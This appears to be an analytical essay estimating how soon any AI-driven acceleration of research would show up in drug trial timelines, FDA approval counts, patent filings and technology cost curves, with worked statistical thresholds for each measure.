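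The median AI company in Haque and Sai-Palm's study took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase I trial, much longer than the advertised times. This figure overstates how long a single drug takes because it includes the time needed to hire staff and build software, but it also leaves out companies that have never reached a trial. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, had not given a drug to anyone by late November 2026, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*.

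Even if the advertised times are accurate, any steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall benefit (Amdahl's law). Insilico's chief executive says the company typically needs 13 months to find a candidate, compared with 4.5 years for traditional research. That is about four times as fast. Judging by rentosertib's timeline, animal tests, manufacturing and paperwork add about another year. If they take a year in both cases, the time to the first trial falls from 66 months to 25, which is 2.6 times as fast.

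At that pace, a project that began in spring 2026, when Twist's gene shipments jumped, would reach its first trial in about mid-2028. The FDA would include its IND in the 2028 count, which can't be complete before the end of December.

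## Trial success, trial length and drug approvals

Drugs that completed development in 2025 typically took ten years from the start of human trials. At that pace, a drug that starts trials in mid-2028 would reach patients in about 2038. AI could improve on this by helping more drugs succeed or by shortening the trials, and each improvement would show up in a different statistic. As of late 2026, small companies that use AI show early signs of higher success rates, but drug development as a whole has become slower. The FDA has approved an unusually large number of new drugs in 2026, though most entered trials long before today's AI models existed.

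### What each statistic measures

In Phase I, researchers give a drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are safe. In Phase II, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. If the results are good, the company asks the FDA for permission to sell the drug.

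A phase's success rate is the share of drugs that move on to the next phase. Over the long run,

approvals per year = drugs entering trials per year × Phase I rate × Phase II rate × Phase III rate × share of applications approved

BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites estimates by PitchBook, a financial data company, that the industry's average success rate is 40% to 65% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II. If we assume rates of 50% for Phase I, 60% for Phase III and 90% for approval applications, about 8 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach the market. Raising the Phase I rate to 75% would increase that to about 12, so approvals would eventually rise by 50%.

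Trial length is not in the formula. Shorter trials would cause only a one-time burst of approvals, unless companies used the time saved to test more drugs.

Success rates also depend on business decisions. A company may drop a promising drug because it has run out of money, or continue with a weak one because it has no other candidates.

### Higher success at a few small companies

The IQVIA Institute's 2026 report compares drugs that small companies developed with and without AI. According to Roland, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I in the latest three-year window, a substantially higher share than of the other drugs. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few AI-enabled drugs had finished Phase III for a comparison.

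Roland calls the AI group relatively small but gives neither its size nor the success rate of the comparison group. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on both. With 20 drugs, for example, a 75% success rate means 15 successes. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 2% of the time if the normal rate is 50%, and about 13% of the time if it is 60%.

In a separate PitchBook analysis, companies built around AI had even higher Phase I success rates, between 80% and 90%, and a 40% success rate in Phase II. But these companies had completed only ten trials. Even if all ten were in Phase II, companies with the industry's usual success rate of 29% would get four or more successes by chance about a third of the time.

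A high Phase I rate could just mean that AI companies are less strict about which drugs they continue. Roland argues that their Phase II rate would then be lower than their peers', and it isn't. The reasoning is sound, but testing it takes far more data. Suppose 50 of 100 ordinary drugs pass Phase I, and 29% of those succeed in Phase II. If an AI company with equally good drugs let 75 through and the extra 25 all failed, its Phase II rate would be about 19%. Reliably distinguishing 19% from 29% would take about 160 Phase II results. Haque and Sai-Palm found only 60 AI-enabled drugs that had even completed Phase I, so this test probably won't be possible before the 2030s.

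The choice of targets could also explain part of the advantage, because many of the AI-designed molecules in IQVIA's group act on targets that biologists already knew. Earlier drugs often show whether acting on such a target is dangerous, which should help a new drug in Phase I whether or not AI designed it. IQVIA compared companies of the same type and size, but Roland doesn't mention matching by target.

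Bilodeau (2026) also warns in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the Phase I advantage may not last in later trials. One of the setbacks she mentions is that VRG50635, a drug Verge Genomics identified with AI for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial.

Industry-wide success rates were the same as the year before, but this isn't evidence against AI, because AI-enabled drugs make up only about 1% of the drugs in trials. If their Phase I success rate rose from 50% to 75%, the industry average would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

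The choice of measure matters too. Citeline (2026) reports that the number of completed trials fell 11% in 2025, from 4,903 in 2024, but that significantly more trials met their main goal. This doesn't contradict IQVIA's finding of unchanged success rates, because a company can stop developing a drug even after a trial meets its goal. The share of trials that ended early was about 19% in both years.

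### Ten years of trials

The total development times in the table come from *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer. They cover the years a drug spends in human trials and in the gaps between trials. The gaps for 2022 and 2024 come from Drug Store News, and the 2025 figure adds the three-month increase that the IQVIA Institute reported.

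| Year | Total development time | Gaps between trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 years | 32 months |
| 2023 | 9.7 years | not available |
| 2024 | 8.9 years | 17 months |
| 2025 | 10 years | about 20 months |

From 2022 to 2024, total time fell by about 13 months. The gaps between trials shrank by 15 months as pandemic disruption faded, but the trials themselves did not get faster.

In 2025 total time rose by 13 months again, and longer gaps account for only three of those months. Enrolment, the time it takes to recruit a trial's patients, rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months, which would add about four more months over three trials in a row.

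Some of the increase may come from a change in the mix of trials. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials recruited faster in 2025 but made up a larger share of the trials that completed enrolment. Suppose cancer trials take 24 months to recruit, other trials take 12, and 30% of trials are for cancer. The average is 15.6 months. If cancer trials speed up to 23 months but their share rises to 45%, the average rises to about 17 months, even though neither group has become slower.

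With only four years of data, the detection rule gives a margin of 1.85 years around the average development time of 9.65 years. The average would have to fall below about 7.8 years, a 19% drop, to stand out. It also responds slowly, because it covers only drugs that have finished and includes the years they spent in trials before any improvement. If AI had doubled the speed of every trial and every gap from January 2026, a drug finishing in mid-2027 would still have taken 8.5 years, and 2028 would be the first year below the threshold.

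IQVIA's publications conflict on whether the productivity of drug development rose or fell in 2025. The IQVIA Institute's summary says that the earlier improvement "was not sustained". O'Dwyer cites the same report but writes that productivity improved, mainly because of better results in late-stage trials.

The Institute's version is more likely to be right. If success rates were unchanged and development took longer, companies achieved less for the time they spent. O'Dwyer's description also closely resembles the previous year's findings. IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* attributed higher productivity in 2024 to more success in Phase III.

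### How many approvals would stand out

The FDA's drug centre approved 50 novel drugs in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*. A drug is novel if nobody has sold its active ingredient in the United States before. The five years average 47.6, with a standard deviation of 6.7. For five observations the multiplier t is 2.78, so the detection rule gives a margin of

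2.78 × 6.7 × 1.095 ≈ 20

and a single year would need about 68 approvals to stand out.

The FDA has published ten years of annual approval counts, so readers can use a different baseline. The 2023 count in that series is 54 instead of 55, perhaps because the agency sometimes reclassifies a drug after the first count.

| Past years used | Average | Standard deviation | Threshold | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
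| 2021–2025 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 68 | 43% |
| 2016–2025 | 46.5 | 10.4 | 71 | 53% |
| 2017–2025 | 49.2 | 6.2 | 64 | 31% |

The ten-year baseline has the highest threshold because it includes 2016, when the FDA approved only 22 drugs.

Most of this noise is unavoidable with such a small count. If approvals came randomly at a steady rate of 47.6 a year, their standard deviation would be the square root of 47.6, or 6.9, which is about the same as in the last five years. Even someone who knew the long-run average exactly would need to see about 61 approvals in a year, a rise of 28%, to conclude that the rate had risen.

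FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 drugs by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025. The first half of the year was ordinary, with 24 approvals by 7 July, compared with 19, 22 and 26 midway through the three previous years (Van Arnum, 2026, *Mid-Year Review*). The FDA approved 22 more in the next three months. If it keeps up that pace, the year will end with about 65, which would pass only the lowest of the three thresholds. At the average pace since January, the year will end with about 60.

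Not all novel drugs are new discoveries. Other countries had already approved 14 of the 46 on the 2025 list. The list also includes Keytruda Qlex, which combines an enzyme with a cancer drug that Americans have used since 2014. Like the yearly IND counts, the approval count leaves out products such as vaccines and gene therapies. With those included, the 2025 total is 58.

Each drug also counts the same, however many people it helps. The 2026 list includes both a treatment for Menkes disease, a rare disorder of copper metabolism, and Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo. Van Arnum cites a forecast that Foundayo will earn $11.1 billion from obesity treatment in 2031. If AI led to better drugs but not more of them, the number of approvals would not show it.

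Companies launched 388 new active substances worldwide from 2021 to 2025, including 79 in 2025. The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years, based on drugs already in late trials and on past success rates. This forecast could serve as a baseline. A lasting rise above 80 a year would mean that more of the drugs in late trials had succeeded than usual, or that some had finished sooner. China would need separate attention, because 30 of the 79 substances launched in 2025 reached the market only there.

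### Changes at the FDA

Approvals depend on the FDA as well as on researchers. In 2025 the agency lost staff to layoffs, buyouts and early retirement, and its drug centre had five directors between the last month of the Biden administration and the end of the year, according to Eglovitch. Bilodeau (2026) describes continuing staff shortages in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. Commissioner Marty Makary has resigned, and his nominated successor, Heidi Overton, was still awaiting confirmation in November 2026.

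These problems had little visible effect on approvals in 2025. The FDA met its deadline for 44 of the 46 drugs it approved. That figure may overstate how often the FDA met its deadlines, because it leaves out drugs whose reviews were late and still unfinished at the end of the year.

The government also shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, which limited reviews of new applications (Van Arnum, 2025, *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation*). This may have pushed some approvals from 2025 into 2026. The FDA usually approves five or six novel drugs in 43 days, and moving that many from one year to the next would change the difference between the two years' totals by 10 to 12.

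Faster reviews could distort the count far more. Makary started a priority voucher programme to cut review times for selected products from 10–12 months to one or two. If the FDA had done this for every novel drug within a single year, it would have brought forward about nine and a half months' worth of decisions. That would have added roughly 38 approvals to the year's count, far more than the 20 or so needed to stand out, without any change in research. The agency quietly shelved the programme in November 2026, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

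### Zasocitinib and rentosertib

The psoriasis drug zasocitinib may become the first approved drug that some people describe as AI-discovered. The FDA is due to decide in early 2027. Approval is likely but not certain. In 2025 the agency approved 46 novel drugs and rejected applications for 18, so it approved a little over 70% of the drugs it decided on.

Approval of zasocitinib in 2027 would be little evidence of what current AI can do, because it would reflect software from the late 2010s. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the drug with simulation software from Schrödinger. The Japanese company Takeda agreed to buy the drug in December 2022, after a successful Phase II trial and two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

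Rentosertib, Insilico's lung disease drug, entered Phase III in September 2026. Phase I had begun in early 2022, and Insilico says it chose the drug's target less than 30 months before that, so the project started in about 2019. If Phase III and the FDA's review take four more years, the drug would reach patients in about 2030, 11 years after the project started.

Insilico's comparison with traditional research implies that finding the target and the molecule by conventional methods would have taken three years longer. The whole project would then have taken 14 years instead of 11, so AI would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

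Neither drug would visibly change the number of approvals. Each would add one to a yearly count that normally varies by about seven.

### Can AI get around the slow steps?

Dario Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten is hard to reconcile with drugs that take a decade to test. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman argues that the slowest parts of research depend little on how fast anyone can read or think. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting people for a clinical study can take years. Laboratories may need months to breed mice with the right genes, and some diseases appear only as the animals age. Ethics boards, legal agreements between universities, hiring and peer review add delays. Blekhman thinks that AI currently speeds up almost none of these steps, and uses Amdahl's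 law to argue that speeding up the rest of research makes little difference.

Blekhman compares AI to the computers of the 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in them, but the economist Robert Solow pointed out in 1987 that the productivity statistics showed no benefit. The gains arrived more than a decade later, after companies had reorganised their work. Blekhman expects AI to transform science eventually, and disagrees with Amodei mainly about how soon that will happen and how much institutions must change first.

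Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. Capable made the rest fast enough by building its own animal facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from AI.

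That conclusion is a little too strong. Nobody would pay veterinarians to stand by if each new design took months, so fast design probably made the other changes worth making. If so, AI and reorganisation deserve joint credit, as computers and reorganisation did in the 1990s. But Capable has sped up experiments on cells and mice, which is weak evidence of how quickly a trial can recruit people.

One reply to Blekhman is that researchers can run more projects at once. This helps only if the projects don't compete for the same scarce resource. Suppose 1,000 patients with a disease join trials each month, and ten trials need 1,000 patients each. All ten can finish recruiting in ten months. If AI doubles the number of trials, recruitment takes 20 months, and the number of trials completed per year stays the same. A rise in both trial starts and enrolment times would suggest this problem. In 2025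 enrolment did take longer, but companies started slightly fewer trials in most areas of medicine, so a surge in new trials doesn't explain the delay.

AI could also shorten some of the slow steps directly. O'Dwyer writes that companies already use it to set up trials and find patients, and are exploring how it could shorten the gaps between trials. But even eliminating all 20 months of gaps would only cut development from ten years to about 8.3, making it 1.2 times as fast.

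Better drug candidates could make a much larger difference. With the success rates assumed earlier, 92 of every 100 drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If AI could identify all these failures in advance, companies could fill the same trials with drugs that work and get almost 13 times as many approvals, even if trials took as long as before. If we measured progress in approvals, Amodei's forecast would require a tenfold increase, which would mean raising the overall success rate from about 8% to 78%.

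That is a very demanding target, and so far there is no evidence of progress towards it in Phase II, where most drugs fail. To predict those failures, AI would have to identify which proteins drive a disease in people, and existing data may not be enough for that. Collecting better data could require the same slow human studies that Blekhman describes. Even if AI could choose drugs perfectly from 2027, those that took ten years to develop would not reach the market until about 2037.

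The success rate in Phase II is therefore a better early test than approvals. Suppose 1,000 drugs a year get a Phase II result. If chance were the only source of noise, a rise from 29% to about 33% between one year and the next, a relative increase of only 14%, would be detectable. Changes in the mix of diseases would add more noise, but the smallest detectable relative increase would probably still be lower than for approvals, and the result would come years earlier.

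Longer development times show that AI has not yet overcome the delays in human trials. But they can't settle whether Blekhman or Amodei is right, because they don't cover grants, hiring or basic research, and Amodei's forecast is about biology as a whole.

Laboratories could test whether AI chooses better drug candidates without waiting for human trials. A commenter on Blekhman's essay suggests an experiment for AI systems such as Robin, which proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Researchers would test a few of the system's low-ranked candidates alongside its top-ranked ones, and repeat this across many searches. If the top-ranked candidates didn't work more often, the ranking would add nothing. The results could be ready within months, although a drug that works on cells in a dish may still fail in patients.

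## Patents

Companies and universities usually apply for a patent on a new drug, material or machine years before anyone can buy it. Patent applications could therefore respond to faster research long before drug approvals or product sales do. But applications are legal documents, and AI can help people write more of them even if it does not help them invent anything.

### From filing to grant

An applicant files a description of an invention and a list of claims, which define what the patent would cover. The patent office normally keeps the application secret for 18 months after the first filing and then publishes it. An examiner searches prior art (earlier patents and publications) to check whether the invention is new and not obvious. The office then grants the patent, or the applicant gives up.

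Applicants have 12 months from the first filing to apply for protection in other countries. Many file a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) administers. This lets them wait until about 30 months after the first filing to pay for patents in individual countries.

Patent statistics use different dates. WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026) counts international applications by filing year but sorts them into fields of technology by publication year, because their contents are confidential until publication. Grant counts use the date of grant, so they mix inventions from several years.

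Suppose researchers start making more inventions in January 2027 and apply for patents immediately. If patent offices keep to their current schedules, the increase would appear as follows.

| Statistic | Increase begins | Figures published |
|---|---|---|
| New US applications | January 2027 | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Applications worldwide | January 2027 | November 2028 |
| International applications | about January 2028 | early 2029 |
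| Published international applications, by field | July 2028 | early 2029 |
| US grants | about May 2029 | late 2029 or early 2030 |

The US office's fiscal year begins in October, so its 2027 total would include only nine months of the increase, and a lasting rise of 20% would appear as 15%. The change may appear sooner in the office's filing figures for each technology centre, which outsiders can download, according to USPTO's *Patents data at a glance*.

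Patent counts that are published promptly can still include older inventions. The European Patent Office (EPO) released its 2025 total on 24 March 2026. That total includes international applications that reach Europe about 31 months after their first filing. An American invention first filed in January 2027 that took this route would join the European count in August 2029.

### Filings, grants and backlogs

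Inventors filed a record 3.9 million patent applications worldwide in 2025. The 6% increase was the fastest in nearly a decade, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), which summarises WIPO's annual report. The other figures in the table come from WIPO's review of international applications, Squires's *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), the EPO's *Demand for European patents exceeds 200 000 for first time* (2026) and Wininger's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026).

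| Count | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications worldwide | 3.9 million | +6% |
| International applications | 275,900 | +0.7% |
| New US applications (fiscal year) | 475,233 | +2% |
| Applications to the EPO | 201,974 | +1.4% |
| Invention patents granted in China | 971,930 | −7% |

The Chinese office received about 1.93 million applications, half the world total, according to IP5 Offices' *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026). But it granted fewer patents than the year before, and its grants of utility models, a cheaper right for simpler inventions, fell by 27%. Wininger's possible explanations include a crackdown on irregular filings and a new examination system for utility models, neither of which would mean that Chinese laboratories had invented less.

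The IP5 Offices also give a much higher US figure, 608,876. Most of the difference is probably requests for continued examination, in which an applicant pays a fee to have a rejected application reconsidered. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* attributes a sharp increase in these requests partly to the US patent office's progress on its backlog. The larger count can therefore grow because examiners are reviewing old inventions faster.

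The US backlog of unexamined applications grew from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to USPTO's *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that the backlog had fallen to about 756,000 by August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision had risen by 11%. USPTO director John Squires explains that examiners have focused on the oldest applications, which raises the average wait for those they finish. In February 2026, applicants waited 22.2 months for a first response and 27.9 months for a final decision.

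Clearing the backlog will also distort the number of grants. The office wants to cut the backlog below 599,000 applications. If examiners did that in three years, they would handle about 52,000 extra applications a year (11% of new filings), and grants would probably rise even if invention did not. GAO doubts the office can reach its goal before 2031, because too many examiners are leaving.

### Materials and medicines

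The total number of patents is a poor guide to laboratory work because so many of them are in computing and telecommunications. Counts in fields that depend on physical experiments are more informative. The table shows WIPO's counts of published international applications in four of these fields.

| Field | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and metallurgy | 4,314 | 4,636 | 4,866 | 5,165 | 5,573 |
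| Organic fine chemistry | 6,155 | 6,496 | 6,384 | 6,215 | 6,366 |
| Biotechnology | 8,747 | 9,336 | 9,694 | 9,752 | 9,369 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 12,160 | 12,561 | 12,430 | 11,748 | 11,500 |

Applications in the two medical fields also fell at the EPO in 2025, by 6.3% in pharmaceuticals and 3.3% in biotechnology, according to the EPO's *Technology Dashboard 2025 at a glance* (2026). But these declines are weak evidence about current AI. WIPO publishes applications after a delay of 18 months, so those it published in 2025 mostly date from July 2023 to June 2024.

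Materials and metallurgy is the only one of the four fields with steady growth. A line fitted to the logarithms of its five counts rises by 6.4% a year and predicts about 5,890 applications for 2026. The typical scatter around the line is only 0.8%. Because the fit uses just five points, the multiplier t is 3.18, and the detection rule gives a margin of

3.18 × 0.0081 × 1.45 ≈ 0.037

so about 6,120 applications, just under 4% above the forecast, would seem to be enough to stand out.

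As with drug approvals, chance alone should make the count vary by about its square root, which here is 77, or 1.3%. The scatter of the past five years was smaller than that, probably by luck. Using 1.3% instead of the observed scatter raises the threshold to about 6,250, which is 6% above the forecast and 12% above the 2025 count. Pharmaceuticals had no steady trend, so the simpler rule for flat series applies and gives a threshold of about 13,450, or 17% above the 2025 count.

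A single company or institute can cause much of such a change. The Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology had 631 published international applications in 2024 and 342 in 2025. If all of them had been in materials, that drop of 289 alone would have been close to the margin of 360. At the EPO, applications from Finland rose by 44% in 2025, probably because Nokia's rose by 89%.

Even a clear rise in materials patents would not show that AI is speeding up science unless batteries could be ruled out as the cause. The European Patent Office (EPO) attributes growth in its materials and production sectors to a boom in battery inventions, which began long before today's AI models. Its figures show that battery applications rose 340% over a decade.

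The publication delay makes it easy to misread the cause of a surge in patents. International applications in pharmaceuticals rose by 12.8% in 2021, and China Daily (2022), reporting WIPO's figures, linked the growth in health technologies to the pandemic. But most applications published in 2021 were first filed between July 2019 and June 2020, many of them before the pandemic began. The pandemic may still have affected the count, because applicants have up to a year after first filing to decide whether to seek protection abroad. In that case, it made existing inventions seem more valuable without necessarily leading to more of them.

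### Patents per researcher

Patent productivity is the number of patents, or patent applications, divided by the number of researchers or by research spending. For applications per researcher, it helps to split the ratio into three parts:

applications per researcher = inventions per researcher × share of inventions patented × applications per patented invention

Suppose a company's researchers each make one invention a year. The company patents 40% of the inventions and files 1.2 applications for each of those, or 0.48 applications per researcher. AI then makes drafting cheaper, so the company patents 50% of its inventions and files 1.4 applications for each. That raises applications per researcher by 46%, to 0.70, although the number of inventions hasn't changed. Applications per researcher would also rise if the company dismissed a fifth of its researchers and filed as many applications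 as before.

Governments can change the second and third parts too. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 set a target of 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people, and the country reached 16, according to CNIPA's *Chinese Mainland Reaches 2.29 mln High-Value Invention Patents in IP Quality Pursuit*. Officials who must meet such a target have a reason to subsidise patents. A subsidy makes weak inventions worth patenting, and removing it can reduce the count even while research speeds up.

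Fees mostly affect when applicants file. The US patent office has used its power to set fees eight times since 2011, Squires says, and applicants may file early to avoid an increase. If they moved one month of filings from one year into the year before, the second year's total would be 15% lower than the first's.

Companies also file patents defensively. A phone maker that fears a lawsuit may collect patents so it can threaten to sue in return. If AI helped its rivals file more, the phone maker might do the same, and the whole industry's patent productivity would rise without any new products.

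### AI drafting and human inventors

There is little direct evidence on AI-written applications. The US patent office's April 2024 guidance imposed no general duty to disclose the use of AI tools, and there seems to be no official count. Squires reports that some people file large numbers of spurious applications without paying the fees or intending to obtain patents. The office set up a unit in 2025 to deal with these and other abuses. AI would make such filings easier to produce, but Squires doesn't say that it caused them.

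If AI drafting had already caused a surge in patent applications, it should appear first where filing is cheap. The 2025 figures fit that pattern, since applications worldwide grew much faster than international ones, but national policies could also explain the difference. In the United States, where AI drafting tools are easy to obtain, new applications rose by only 2%, and by September 2025 they had shown no jump like the one in combinatorics papers the following year. Lawyers' fees and filing costs probably limit growth, since applicants still have to pay them when software writes the text.

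The current US rules on inventorship are in the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025), which withdrew the 2024 guidance and returned to one standard for all inventions. Only a human can be an inventor, and AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The human must have "conceived" the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

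The 2024 guidance applied the Pannu factors, a test for joint inventors, to people who worked with AI. The test requires, among other things, that each person made a significant contribution. The office now applies it only when several humans are involved, since AI can't be a joint inventor. Examiners should reject any application that names an AI system as an inventor.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and it returns a complete structure that works. Under the rules, it is unclear whether the chemist counts as the inventor. Having only a goal isn't conception, but the chemist can describe the molecule in full after reading the answer. The guidance allows AI to generate ideas for a human inventor but doesn't specify how much the human must add. The office normally presumes that the people named on the form are the true inventors, so the question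 may not arise until someone challenges the patent in court.

These rules make attribution harder. Every American patent must name a human inventor, so the list of inventors can't show how much AI contributed. Applicants also have a reason to play down AI's role, because they could lose the patent if they admit that no human conceived the invention.

### Quality measures

Researchers use several measures to separate important patents from trivial ones, but each takes longer than counting applications. The delays below assume a first filing in the United States and current waiting times.

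| Measure | What it may indicate | Delay after first filing |
|---|---|---|
| Filing in several countries | The owner expects the invention to repay the cost | 1 to 2.5 years |
| Textual novelty | The wording differs from that of earlier patents | 1.5 years |
| First US renewal | The owner still thinks the patent is worth paying for | about 5.8 years |
| Citations in the five years after publication | Later applicants or examiners found it relevant | 6.5 years |

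Patent filings abroad are the most useful early measure. International applications grew by 4.4% a year from 2012 to 2020, judging by the yearly totals in WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2022 Executive Summary* (2022). From 2020 to 2025 they grew by only 0.1% a year. After filing an international application, applicants can seek patents in individual countries. They did so 645,100 times in 2024, 3.7% less than in 2023, mostly for inventions first filed between mid-2021 and mid-2022.

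Raw counts of patent applications can rise while more selective counts fall, as happened in India in 2025. Indian patent applications rose by 37.5%, to 105,163, and that increase of nearly 29,000 was about 13% of the worldwide rise. But international applications from India fell by 32.4%. China's international applications grew by 5.3%, but its inventors filed only about 4 of them for every 100 applications they made anywhere, compared with 11 for American inventors and 12 for German inventors. These ratios are rough because an invention filed in several countries counts more than once in the total.

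Software can measure the textual novelty of a patent application as soon as it is published, by comparing its words with those of earlier patents. However, a language model can describe a familiar device in unusual terms, or a new one in standard phrases. A better test is whether later patents use the new vocabulary, but that takes several more years.

AI may also distort citations. US examiners have had to use AI search tools on every application since July 2025, and Squires says the tools have led to more citations of foreign prior art. So a Japanese patent could gain citations because American examiners have become better at finding it. Renewals avoid this problem, but they depend on a company's finances as well as the merits of its inventions.

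### The Toner-Rodgers paper

Comparing scientists who have an AI tool with similar scientists who don't would avoid many of these problems. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appeared to have made such a comparison. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly introduced an AI tool for designing materials to different teams in random order, starting in 2022. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patent applications and produced 17% more product innovations.

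The result looked plausible for several reasons. If teams had received the tool in random order, money, policy or ambition could not explain the difference between them. The reported gains were smaller closer to the product, as they are in software development. The paper also claimed that the new materials and patents were more novel, which answered the objection that AI had only produced more paperwork. GNoME had made headlines a year earlier, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

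According to the Wall Street Journal, a computer scientist with experience in materials research approached Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. He asked how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They couldn't resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the paper's findings. It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish the review's findings.

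Readers could not have found the problem in public patent records in time. When the paper appeared, applications first filed after about May 2023 would normally still have been secret, and readers couldn't look up older ones without knowing the company's name. The paper now provides no evidence for or against a speed-up, and its 39% figure can't be used as an estimate of AI's effect on patenting.

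The more rigorous studies support only modest claims. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used job advertisements and employment records to measure how much American companies invested in AI during the 2010s. Companies that invested more grew faster and obtained more trademarks and product patents, but their productivity did not clearly rise. The data predate ChatGPT, and successful companies may simply have been more willing to invest in AI. The AlphaFold study by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found links to patents no stronger for AlphaFold than for other advances in the same field.

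A convincing test would randomize which research teams at a named company get an AI tool first, with the planned comparisons registered in advance. It would also count inventions before the lawyers decide which to patent. If the trial ran from January through December 2027, the company could report its filings in early 2028, but outsiders couldn't read the last applications until mid-2029.

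## Cost and performance of physical technologies

Improvements in the cost and performance of finished products are hard to fake. A company can't keep lowering the price of a battery unless it finds cheaper ways to make one, and customers soon notice a solar panel that produces less electricity than promised. Patent counts are easier to inflate, because a company can patent an invention that nobody wants. But cost and performance respond slowly to research, because a new material has to go through testing, factory design and construction before it affects prices. This process took 11 years for lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material.

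### Steady trends

The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database collects the past costs of many technologies. Farmer and Lafond studied 66 technologies, from transistors to milk, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), taking most of their data from this database. They found that 53 had become significantly cheaper. Crude oil and petrol had not, and nuclear electricity had become more expensive.

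The costs of the 53 technologies tended to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. For example, the price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. These trends already include the benefits of earlier research tools, such as computer simulation, so costs will keep falling at the old rate unless AI adds more than those tools did.

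Farmer and Lafond got their best forecasts by assuming that shocks to costs are permanent:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + shock

If a shock makes solar panels 20% cheaper this year, next year's forecast starts from the lower price. Shocks therefore pile up, and the further ahead one looks, the larger a departure must be to stand out. For a forecast h years ahead, based on n past yearly changes with standard deviation K, the margin on the logarithmic scale is

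t × K × √(h + h²/n)

The h term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the h²/n term comes from uncertainty about the average yearly change. The table applies the formula to four of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, assuming that each year from now on brings two years' worth of progress.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Noise (K) | Years until the faster trend stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
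| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | about 1 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | about 4 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | about 8 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | about 13 |

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have noisier costs, so a doubling of the rate of improvement would show up sooner in the price of milk than in the price of DNA sequencing. The figures in the last column are optimistic because the calculation leaves out another of their findings, that each year's shock partly carries over into the next. With the correlation that best fits their data, the wait for solar panels grows from 13 years to about 37.

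The records end too early to show any effect of current AI. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) ends in 2013, and many of its chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. The records are useful for estimating how much costs normally vary, but newer data has to come from other sources.

### Solar panels, batteries and corn

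Farmer and Lafond's model, fitted to data up to 2013, implies a solar panel price of about 25 cents a watt in 2025, with a 95% range from 5 cents to about $1.20. In 2025, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 money. Prices have fallen much faster than the old trend, but they are still within the model's 95% range, so the difference could be due to chance.

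Much of the recent fall came from oversupply rather than better research. Chinese companies had built far more factories than the world needed, and many were selling at a loss. Costs can also fall because companies learn from making more of a product, a pattern known as Wright's law. Farmer and Lafond cite a comparison in which Wright's law predicted costs about as well as a simple time trend. If new data centres increased demand for batteries, for instance, larger production runs could make batteries cheaper even if no battery researcher used AI.

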